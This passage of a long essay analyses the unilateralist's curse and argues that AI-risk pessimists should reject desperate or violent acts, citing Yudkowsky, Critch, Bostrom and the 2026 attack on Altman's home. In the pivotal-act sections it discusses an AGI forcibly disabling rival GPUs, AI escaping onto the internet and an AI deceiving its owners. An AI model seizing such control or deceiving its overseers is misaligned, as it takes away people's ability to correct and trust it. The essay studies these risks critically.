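| Who decides | Chance of acting when the right baseline is 50% | Chance of acting when the right baseline is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One group, for everyone | 8% | 79% |
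| Any group whose estimate is above 80% | 35% | over 99% |
| Any group whose estimate is above about 89% | 8% | 98% |
| A majority of the five groups | 0.5% | 94% |
| All five, by averaging their log odds | 0.1% | 97% |

Voting and averaging nearly eliminate the mistake and still lead to action in most cases where acting helps. This is perhaps the best reply to a pessimist who worries that deferring to others means doing nothing while the world ends. The reply assumes that the others would act if they thought the danger was great enough, and that there is time to ask them.

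Armstrong (2016) thinks society already deals with the curse in many ordinary situations. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should probably pass it on for testing, because the later stages exist to catch such problems. Armstrong also finds it hard to imagine one city starting to cool the planet against everyone else's wishes, since countries usually settle such questions through long negotiations.

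Armstrong thinks people need to take the unilateralist's curse most seriously in three cases: small chances of extreme disaster, badly regulated fields, and new technologies. Most of the drastic acts that pessimists consider involve at least one of these. A pessimist who acts secretly also avoids the institutions that might have caught her mistake.

### Optimists can make the same mistake

The curse affects anyone who overrates an act, including optimists. Suppose several companies can each launch a technology with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each will do so only if it estimates the risk at below 5%. If their estimates err in the same way as those of the pessimistic groups, each has about a 6% chance of launching. The chance that at least one launches is about 26% with five companies and about 71% with twenty. The company most optimistic about safety launches first, even if all the others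 are right to wait.

Armstrong gives future AI as an example of a new, badly regulated technology that carries a small chance of extreme disaster. He thinks large technology companies should take the unilateralist's curse into account, because they can release a product to a huge number of people before regulators respond. Small companies have less need to, because regulators can more easily correct their mistakes.

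A pessimist can reasonably cite this argument for expecting a catastrophe. If many companies can launch the technology, she should set the baseline risk higher than if one careful company controlled it. But the same argument applies to her plan to sabotage them. If there are many potential saboteurs, whoever goes ahead has probably overestimated either the technology's danger or the benefits of sabotage.

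The problem reverses when one person can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything weeps except one giantess, so he has to stay. In the model, if an act has a true value of +1 and any one of four people can block it, somebody blocks it about half the time.

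The principle of conformity therefore doesn't always favour caution in the everyday sense. A pessimist who could veto a useful vaccine because she fears an accident should be more reluctant to use her veto if most well-informed people want the vaccine. A government that could wreck a safety treaty by refusing to ratify it should hesitate if every other government thinks the treaty is worthwhile.

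### People with different interests

Economists who study climate engineering worry about a similar problem with a different cause. Cooling the planet may be so cheap that the country wanting the lowest temperature can impose it on everyone else. According to *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, Wagner and Weitzman called such a country a "free driver" in 2012, and Weitzman later developed a formal model of the problem. A free driver may understand the effects well but just prefer a cooler world than its neighbours do.

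In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bologna. They ran six sessions with 24 students each. The students made decisions in teams of two, and in the main part of the experiment six teams played together for 15 rounds. Each team chose how much to produce, and the total affected all six teams. The instructions did not mention the climate.

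The ideal total was 2 for two teams, 6 for two, and 10 for two. Each team lost 4 points for every unit it produced and another 10 for every unit by which the total differed from its ideal. The teams' combined earnings would have been highest at a total of 6. Instead, the total averaged 9.8, almost exactly what the teams with the highest ideal wanted, and those teams produced 86% of the units. Combined earnings were 82% of the maximum possible.

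In half the sessions, teams could also cancel out what others had produced. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but individual totals varied widely. Only 4.4% were exactly 6, while about 23% were zero or less and about 16% were 15 or more. Combined earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, about half of what theory had predicted. Most of the unexpected loss came from this variation, which arose because teams could not tell what the others would do.

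This result suggests that letting people undo one another's acts can make matters worse. If one country cools the planet and another tries to warm it again, both may suffer more than if the second had tolerated the cooling. However, the students knew for certain what effects their choices would have, and real countries could negotiate or threaten one another. *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, a follow-up experiment by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, let participants pay one another to produce less. In theory these payments should have solved the problem, but they made only a modest difference, especially when there were many teams.

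The right remedy depends on whether the actors are mistaken or have different interests. If the engineers have overestimated the chance of collapse, better evidence might persuade them to stay on the ground. A country that wants cooling because its own farmers would benefit has no reason to change its mind if its climate model proves correct, but it might still accept a binding rule or a payment. Real disputes often involve both error and self-interest, since countries that would gain from an act may also find it easy to believe that the act is safe.

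### Whether people act too often

The model shows what happens if people follow their own judgment, but not whether they do. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on this question with 1,518 participants. Some used imagined scenarios with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were games played for money by members of the public. In every case, the people who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. In a real example, a team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, when other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

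Lewis and colleagues found that people usually imposed events too often. As the model predicts, they tended to go ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that seemed desirable. That reluctance partly offset the curse and reduced the number of mistakes when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

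This second finding is somewhat reassuring, since many drastic acts have high stakes and only a few people could take them. But a pessimist may also feel responsible for the deaths she could have prevented, and it is unclear which feeling would be stronger. More encouragingly, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that companies bidding in federal auctions coped impressively well with the winner's curse. However, companies that bid regularly can learn from their losses, and someone trying to save the world may get only one attempt.

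### Useful dissenters

The most common objection to the principle of conformity is that many great advances came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the sun. They call this implication embarrassing and accept that universal conformity might have made history worse.

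They reply that people may remember successful dissenters more easily than unsuccessful ones. Even if dissent did more good than harm, that may have been because scholars were far too obedient for other reasons, and the curse happened to correct some of their excessive caution. Or humanity may have been lucky. Many acts of scientific defiance were in effect one large bet on the benefits of science, so their success is weaker evidence than if each had been a separate gamble.

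These replies have different implications for people today. If humanity was lucky, people should become more cautious now. If the curse was correcting too much obedience, removing it could do harm wherever people are still too obedient. Bostrom and colleagues think scientists may no longer be too obedient, because they now win prizes and honours for being original.

David Hornbein disagrees in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He thinks people still face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the fear of losing their jobs, being sued or going to prison, and that better ways of doing things are hard to find. He thinks a general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles and slow progress. He also points out that the 2016 version of the paper leaves out Galileo and most of the discussion of science. His own examples of beneficial unilateralists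 include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov.

Schindler and Tubman rescued people from persecution, and failure could hardly have destroyed the world. Petrov showed independent judgment in 1983 when he decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, but he is a poor example of taking drastic action because a catastrophe seems likely, since he doubted the warning and avoided escalation. A long record of successful dissent is weak evidence about acts that could kill everyone, because failure would do far more harm than in almost any earlier case.

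One commenter on Hornbein's post similarly suggests that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology has changed. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. Both could be right, since earlier generations may have been wrong to think their inventions threatened everyone, and a later generation could still be right about its own. A pessimist cannot settle the question by saying how dangerous the new technology looks to her, because her judgment of the danger is in dispute.

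Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need special caution. But he thinks people in those areas already understand the dangers, and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. He would prefer critics to explain what specific harm an act might do. Asking for this is reasonable when the harm is easy to foresee, but less helpful with an act like releasing rabbits, where supporters fail to imagine the worst consequences.

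### Who should have a say

Another objection is that teaching people to defer to a group can strengthen groups that should not have power. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of several mafia bosses who form a cartel that any one of them can destroy by leaving. The rest of society is better off if the bosses leave whenever they feel like it, and teaching them to respect the majority would make the cartel stronger.

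The case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, raises the same problem. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought he should not leak them. If he had followed an imagined vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. But many members of the public, and opponents of the war around the world, might have voted for the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Ellsberg could have counted these outsiders too.

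A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* thinks Ellsberg and Galileo were not really in the situation the model describes, because the people around them did not share their idea of the common good. Officials have an obvious reason to vote against publishing a document that reveals their misconduct. The commenter thinks the curse is more relevant to effective altruists, who are more likely to share goals.

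Counting outsiders creates another difficulty, because they may lack information that nobody can safely give them. Scientists who have discovered how to make HIV spread through the air cannot ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing it. They could instead imagine how people would vote if they knew, but then they would again be relying on their own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that a vote limited to people capable of an act may be biased in its favour, because anyone who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out.

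That bias could be severe in the case of the engineers who want to cool the planet. They own aircraft and sulphate because they want to use them, while the farmers who depend on the monsoon own neither. The engineers may easily win a vote limited to people with aircraft ready to fly, but may lose one that includes the farmers. National law would not fully solve the problem, because the most enthusiastic government could give the engineers permission on behalf of everyone else.

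## Pessimists who argue against desperate measures

The unilateralist's curse gives other people a reason to distrust a pessimist's judgment, but some pessimists have their own reasons for rejecting desperate acts, even though they think the danger is just as great. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In April 2022 he published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that this does not justify desperate schemes.

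Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April, which left readers unsure how seriously to take it. A colleague later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed, that the only jokes were the title and the answer to the last question, where Yudkowsky half pretends that everything before it was an April Fool's joke. The colleague added that the "0%" chance was not literal, and that MIRI did not expect its staff to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and only five had replied, with estimates of the danger between 66% and 98%.

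### Counting in log odds

The post begins with the worry that people may feel their work is pointless if humanity's chance of survival is close to zero, since doubling it would still leave it close to zero. Yudkowsky suggests that they try to help humanity die with more dignity. He measures dignity in log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one bit.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
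|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Doubling the odds of survival, which is a gain of one bit, saves far more lives in expectation when the chance of survival is near 50% than when it is near zero. Yudkowsky seems to agree, because he says he worked hardest when the chance looked like about 50% and now tries a little less hard. The log odds scale is mainly a way to stay motivated when survival looks unlikely.

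Measuring survival in log odds instead of probability doesn't change the break-even rule for a single choice, since anything that raises the chance of survival also raises its log odds. But a pessimist could go wrong by averaging the changes in log odds across a gamble's outcomes. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a gamble is equally likely to raise it to 2% or cut it to 0.25%. The average is 1.125%, so the gamble makes survival more likely. In log odds, though, the gamble either gains about one bit or loses about two, an average loss of about half a bit, so it looks like a bad bet. Yudkowsky's case against desperate schemes does not depend on this averaging.

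### Betting on a miracle

In one of the post's questions, an imaginary reader has a clever plan for saving the world. The reader proposes to ignore strong arguments that the plan cannot work, because if they are right "we're all dead anyways". Yudkowsky replies that this person has left the real world for an imaginary one that is easier to save.

By the break-even rule, when the baseline chance of catastrophe is 95%, the act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance is slightly worse than the harmless alternative with a 4% rescue chance. A pessimist who mistakenly assumes that the act will work will think it adds 94 percentage points to the chance of survival, and will see no reason to consider the alternative.

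This mistake resembles a sensible idea. An effort makes a difference only if it works, so people can reasonably devote themselves to long shots. But they should remember how unlikely success is when they decide what else to give up. Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something went unexpectedly right and people were in a position to use it. Someone who has staked everything on one unlikely development will probably be unprepared to use a different one.

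Yudkowsky also thinks these assumptions accumulate. A planner who has ignored one unwelcome fact soon meets another, and ignores it for the same reason. If she makes five independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 3,125. He says that even if it were rational to risk everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do so only once in her life, and that people who reason this way rarely count how many such assumptions they have made.

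Another argument is that plans that look fairly promising are less likely to work than they seem. Making advanced AI safe is a new problem, and nobody can fully test a solution in advance. Yudkowsky says that in such a field, a plan that seems certain to work might have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance will not work at all. He offers no data for these figures. He compares the problem to building rockets, where an engineer's mistake usually makes the rocket explode and almost never makes it fly better than planned.

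The claim about 40% plans is too strong if taken literally, but a weaker version would still matter. If an act has a 40% chance of rescue and a 20% chance of harm, its break-even probability is 33%, so even a moderate pessimist could justify it. If the chance of rescue is really 1%, the break-even probability is 95%.

Desperate schemes can reduce whatever chance remains of avoiding catastrophe. They take money and talented people away from better work. Public panic makes everyone who shares the fear look foolish. Lying to keep people calm or win their support destroys trust that would be needed if a real opportunity appeared. Yudkowsky thinks some people naturally notice such consequences when they consider robbing a bank for charity, and that people who don't notice them should not try to reason about consequences at all.

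### Does more pessimism mean more restraint?

Yudkowsky describes himself as a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending. He says he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would save the world, and he believes no such act exists. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. On this view, a hopeless situation is a reason to behave well, because breaking the rules would achieve nothing.

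Pessimism can count against a desperate act if the reasons for expecting catastrophe are also reasons to doubt that the act would work. This reverses the argument that pessimists have little to lose, but only if the chance of rescue falls fast enough as the danger rises. Suppose an act has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 50%, the act breaks even with a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the baseline risk is 95%, it needs only about a 1% chance. For an act that breaks even at 50%, becoming more pessimistic and moving to 95% therefore counts against it only if the same evidence also makes it at least nineteen times less likely to work.

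Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism could weaken the case for desperate measures. In a 2022 post, he says that if the most careful AI companies stopped, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If so, stopping any one company achieves little. A pessimist who traces the danger to a single reckless laboratory might consistently conclude that stopping it would achieve a lot.

One commenter argued that people should break moral rules if doing so improved the odds of survival by even one part in 100,000. Another replied that hardly anyone can judge such small effects, and that people often mistake a loss for a tiny improvement. This is a serious problem for desperate schemes, because when the expected gain is that small, even slightly underestimating the harm is enough to turn it into a loss.

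### Playing to your outs

Many readers found Yudkowsky's talk of dying depressing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022), who works on AI safety, suggested the card players' advice to "play to your outs," which he knew from *Magic: The Gathering*. He thought Yudkowsky's strategy was right but that most people would pursue it better if they were trying to win. He mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

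Ladish thought that someone who sees no way to survive should spend her time looking for one, rather than pick an unlikely plan and pretend it will work. If survival requires several things to go right, she can reasonably work on one of them even if she doubts the others will happen. He also said that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, so his advice does not justify carrying them out.

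Several commenters remained worried. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive, so a person who plays to the outs she can think of may destroy others she has not noticed. She can make this mistake without consciously believing that no one else will find a solution, if she forgets to ask whether someone might.

Humanity might survive because the pessimist is wrong about the danger. If she puts the baseline risk of catastrophe at 95%, humanity survives in the other 5% of cases, and she may not be able to say what would happen in most of them. Suppose an act has a 1% chance of rescuing humanity where it would otherwise be lost, and a 20% chance of doing fatal harm where it would otherwise survive. Out of 100 cases, the act would save an average of 0.95 and lose 1. If she counts only the ways of surviving that she can foresee, the act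 looks to her like a small chance of success with no downside.

Another commenter pointed out that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem. The slogan could therefore do harm even if it encouraged far more good plans than bad ones. If each good plan raised the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point and each dangerous one lowered it by two points, the slogan would have to inspire more than twenty good plans for every dangerous one to help on balance. Ladish agreed that the worry was legitimate, but thought people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

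A third objection was that the advice does not work for a crowd. If a hundred people with no shared leadership each play to their own outs, they may get in one another's way. One might try to win an AI company's trust while another tries to ruin the company. A card player doesn't have this problem because she alone decides how to play her hand.

### Judgment that people cannot trust

Yudkowsky had earlier given a more general reason for restraint. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) suggests that people run on "corrupted hardware": evolution has made them sincerely believe that they want power for the good of the group, but once they have it they tend to use it for themselves. This bias feels like seeing the facts clearly, so someone's belief that everyone would be better off with her in charge is poor evidence that they would be.

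He therefore recommends a rule that sounds contradictory: for the good of the group, nobody should cheat to gain power, even when cheating would benefit the group. He thinks people who follow such rules get better results than people who calculate each case afresh, though he does not regard the rules as sacred. Creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule, because they would greatly overestimate the harm they did by benefiting themselves and might even refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

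*Ethical Injunctions*, written the same month, gives a second reason for strict rules. Some kinds of action usually turn out well but occasionally end in a disaster nobody had considered. Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

The argument from corrupted hardware is most convincing when the plan would give the planner power, as founding a dominant AI company would. It is weaker when she can expect only disgrace and a prison sentence, although she may still be drawn to the idea of being the person who saved the world. Either kind of plan risks unforeseen disaster.

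Yudkowsky considers the obvious objection that someone who knows about these problems could redo the calculation to allow for them. Suppose that only one in a hundred drastic acts of some kind would help, and that a person approves of 90% of the helpful ones and 30% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 such acts, she would approve of 90 that help and 2,970 that do harm, so an act she approves of has only about a 3% chance of helping. If she knows these rates, she will conclude from her own calculation that she should hold back, and she does not need a rule.

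But she may decide her case is an exception. If she is twice as likely to decide this when the act really is helpful as when it isn't, the 3% rises to about 6%. If she believes she is twenty times as likely, she will raise it to about 38%. Her answer now depends on how well she can recognise exceptions, and the same bias may affect that judgment. As Yudkowsky asks, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He says he would want an AI to shut down automatically if it ever decided to deceive its programmers, because an AI that stopped to reconsider would probably decide to carry on.

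A pessimist can therefore allow for bias, but she cannot safely check the correction by herself. She could compare her past forecasts with what happened, or ask people who would gain nothing from the plan. She could also decide what evidence would justify an exception before she is tempted to make one. Yudkowsky observes that when people think they have outgrown their moral rules, they nearly always want looser ones. If they were only correcting errors, some would presumably adopt stricter ones.

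The argument from bias is harder to defend when the stakes are high, because even a 3% chance that an act would help can justify it if the possible benefit is more than 33 times the possible harm. A reader of the 2008 essay asked what happens to the argument when one death would save 500 people. Pessimists who rely on the argument have no good answer unless a mistake could also do damage on the same scale. In the engineers' case it could, because a mistaken flight might cause the collapse they fear. For a smaller crime, pessimists need other reasons to hold back.

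Yudkowsky is not sure that any rule should be absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic research. A watchman had found them on board but let them stay because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. They did not warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany would very probably have failed to build a bomb anyway, but says he cannot criticise what the saboteurs did. They were fighting an enemy that had occupied their country, so their case is a weak precedent for someone acting on their own forecast.

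### The charge of inconsistency

Critics say that anyone who really expected extinction would accept violence to prevent it, so people who predict extinction and condemn violence must be either dangerous or insincere. The charge became common in April 2026 after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both campaign groups condemned the attack. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* asks what moral framework allows people who fear extinction to do no more than write articles and give speeches. It argues that if they are utilitarians, a larger threat must justify a more extreme response, and that their beliefs set "no logical ceiling on justified action". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the attack the logical outcome of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book.

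Some people who make the charge are not trying to discredit the pessimists. One contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky publishes, said that a call to violence would not be right but that it seemed inconsistent for people with such beliefs not to discuss violence. Others replied that Yudkowsky had discussed it several times, and that nobody knew enough to be sure a given measure would reduce the danger, citing environmentalists who made global warming worse by opposing nuclear power.

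The charge confuses the probability of extinction with the probability that violence would prevent it. Soares replied, "High stakes don’t transform bad strategies into good ones" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, 2026). The charge would also apply to many of the people it is meant to defend. In 2015, Altman himself called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

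Some critics say that pessimists should stop predicting extinction because someone might respond with violence. Yudkowsky ridicules the idea that a danger cannot be real if believing in it might have bad effects. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and shares the fear of extinction, thinks people should be free to make the causal claim that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone, if they believe it. But he wants them to stop calling AI developers murderers, even if they think the word is accurate.

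### Why pessimists say violence would fail

Lawfare describes Yudkowsky's pessimism as stable since 2022, so the 2025 book did not mark a change of outlook. His arguments against desperate acts have not changed much either. His fullest answer to the charge is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published three days after the attack.

Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence cannot stop AI, because no single person or company is essential to it. If the head of a leading laboratory tried to close it, the owners would replace him. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to use. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but he thinks a small reduction in AI research saves no one and only delays everyone's death slightly. He does support governments using force to uphold a treaty, because he thinks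 people can foresee lawful force and avoid it.

He compares violence against AI developers to killing puppies because one's child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't treat cancer, however certain the diagnosis. A commenter found the comparison unfair because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the head of an AI company has some influence over AI. The commenter suggested imagining a parent who attacks smokers instead. Smoking is at least connected with the disease, but attacking smokers wouldn't help the child either.

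The argument is less decisive for someone who thinks a delay could save lives. If researchers are making progress on safety, even a short delay has some value. But the delay has to be worth more than the damage done in achieving it, and Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both think that damage would be severe. An act with one chance in a thousand of preventing extinction does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of an effective law by more than that. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, warned that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, according to The AI Daily Brief. Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting pessimists for being peaceful, which he takes as a sign that violence would help the other side.

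Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. One commenter disputed this, pointing to the American revolutionaries and saying that former members of the Weathermen, a violent American group of the 1970s, now hold prestigious university posts. Another replied that successful careers do not show that the group achieved its political aims. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protests do not work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. A critic of that review suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence.

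The general statistics are therefore open to some doubt, and they concern movements with very different aims. Yudkowsky's point about replaceable people and companies is more relevant, because it explains why violence would fail in this case.

### If violence did work

Mowshowitz says that violence would be wrong even if it were effective. He complains that when a pessimist calls violence ineffective, critics infer that she would approve of it if it worked. He thinks people discuss its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its immorality, which nearly everyone already accepts. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the group exists because it believes everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe.

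Only the moral objection would be unaffected by proof that violence reliably prevented extinction. The argument about replaceable companies would be false, and so would the argument about backlash, at least if the proof covered every later effect. The unpredictability of unlawful force would still be a real harm, but a small one compared with extinction.

Even if violence were sometimes effective, the argument from corrupted judgment would still partly hold, because the people tempted to use violence might be unable to recognise when it would work. But the argument would not apply if the facts were certain. Yudkowsky considers replying that people can never be that certain, and admits that this seems to him like a dodge.

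A person who judges acts only by their results would therefore have to accept violence in the imagined case, but she can consistently reject it in the real one. Similarly, a surgeon who would amputate a leg to save a patient's life can refuse to amputate when it would not help, without believing that the patient is healthy.

People who believe in moral rules also have to decide whether to allow exceptions. Mowshowitz says he allows none, though he accepts the state's use of force to enforce the law. One of his readers objected that states began in violence, and that people sometimes have to rebel against corrupt ones. People who allow an exception for extreme emergencies, as Walzer does, must still show that breaking the rule is necessary, and it cannot be necessary if it would not work. Their moral objection, unlike Mowshowitz's, therefore depends partly on whether breaking the rule would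 work.

*Dossier* says that no prominent pessimist has explained what to do if democracy proves too slow. But Yudkowsky had already answered in 2022 that if everything else has failed and humanity is going to die, he would rather it died without lying to itself or giving up its ethics for nothing. That answer will not satisfy anyone who thinks a desperate act might succeed, but it follows from his belief that none would.

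## Drastic action taken jointly instead of alone

Yudkowsky rejects desperate measures because he believes none would work. In June 2022, two months after the post on dignity, he described a kind of act that would work if anyone could carry it out safely. Some people who share his fear replied that no single group should plan anything so drastic, and many people and institutions should bring about the change together.

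### Why Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that humanity has a deadline for making advanced AI safe, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading group can destroy the world with AI, five more groups will be able to as well. He thinks that if the strongest groups all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide.

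A group that builds a harmless AI has not solved the problem, because a careless rival may build a lethal one six months later. Yudkowsky concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a pivotal act that prevents anyone else from destroying the world. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate. He says he chose it because it slightly overstates how powerful the act would have to be. He expects any act that would work to shock people, and using this example lets him truthfully say that he is not proposing the act he names.

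Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking whether they would still work on an AI capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever proposals fail. People have also looked for a milder act that would still stop every rival but that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. He believes there isn't one, and compares an AI doing anything pivotal to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers keep it under control.

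Yudkowsky writes that if an AI could perform a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, he would take it. Suppose the gamble were harsher, with a 50% chance that the AI kills everyone and a 50% chance that it makes the world safe. Someone whose baseline probability of catastrophe is 95% would want to switch it on, because that raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. Someone whose baseline is 10% would want to destroy it, because switching it on lowers the chance from 90% to 50%.

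### The harm done by planning one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts much of this argument. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values, and that if the first AGI is safe but the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to shut down the others by force. He says he has met at least a dozen people who seriously believe it should.

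Critch's main objection is to how planning such an act affects a company in the years before it. A company that plans to attack all its rivals must hire people willing to do so, or at least to tolerate it. Such people will find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect colleagues who hold more ordinary opinions. If the company does develop a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, and may do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

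Rivals will probably find out, because employees change jobs and talk. They will have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will hurry to finish first and take more risks. Critch adds in his second post that a technology executive should be nervous about employing such people. A developer who would break into other companies for the greater good might also turn an AI against her employer.

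A calculation that considers only the act leaves out the harm that planning it can do. Suppose the baseline chance of catastrophe is 80%, and a company planning a pivotal act has a 20% chance of ever being able to attempt it. If attempted, the act has a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen and a 20% chance of causing one that otherwise wouldn't, so it would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. Since the company has only a 20% chance of getting that far, the plan adds 4 points on average. But the plan may also frighten rivals into cutting corners, even if the company never attempts the act. If that raises the baseline to 85%, the chance of survival with the plan is 19.5%, slightly lower than the 20% without it.

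Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he does not want AI companies planning to build these tools. Using an AGI for this purpose would add another danger, because the AGI might be deceiving its owners.

### Many hands instead of one

Critch set out his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published later in June 2022. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to make humanity safe, and a pivotal process is a way of reaching it through many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal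 process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be more practical, since nobody would have to hire would-be saboteurs or alarm everyone else. A company does not need AGI to begin. While working toward AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

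A process that needs many participants also offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because if one government overestimates the danger, the others can refuse to install the devices.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such measures are scary. He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was less scary until Critch described it in more detail.

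The commenters' discussion supports part of his complaint. One commenter, who worked on hardware and software systems, explained how to protect the network's computers from attack but doubted that anyone could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. A detector would shut down harmless machines if it were too sensitive and let the rogue AI escape if it were not sensitive enough. The commenter also asked what would happen if a system in the United States detected a suspected rogue AI in China. Unless China had agreed beforehand, someone would still have to decide whether to use force across a border.

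### If agreement comes too late

Critch admits that his process would require humanity to solve many coordination problems, and he does not claim that it will. Many of his critics see this as the central problem. A commenter on his first post said that supporters of pivotal acts doubted that evidence would persuade global institutions, and denied that they were committing a fallacy. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote, adding that telling someone a task belongs to the United Nations does not help if she cannot get the United Nations to care.

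Another commenter suggested that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other. Someone who could build a perfectly safe superhuman AI in a basement would need no allies, and someone who ruled the world would need no special technology, but real plans require some of both. This suggests that a pessimist with little political influence should try to gain some, as well as look for a more powerful machine.

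A longer reply distinguished between making one project safer and making a disaster less likely overall. Early in the covid pandemic, the American drug regulator banned some tests, which reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more damage. The commenter argued that rules that slow down a careful AI project may similarly raise the overall chance of a disaster, even though they make that project less likely to cause one. The commenter expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without such rules, and feared that extra steps would leave the careful projects too little time or tempt their developers to cut corners.

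This is a good objection to delay, but the comparison still depends on how likely countries are to agree. Suppose there is time to try only one of two plans. The engineers' flight has a 10% chance of rescue and a 20% chance of harm. A joint plan has a 50% chance of rescue and a 2% chance of harm, if countries agree to it in time.

| Baseline probability of catastrophe | Gain from acting alone, in percentage points | Gain from the joint plan if countries agree | Chance of agreement at which the two are equal |
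|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 39.6 | 10% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 47.4 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 49.5 | 20% |

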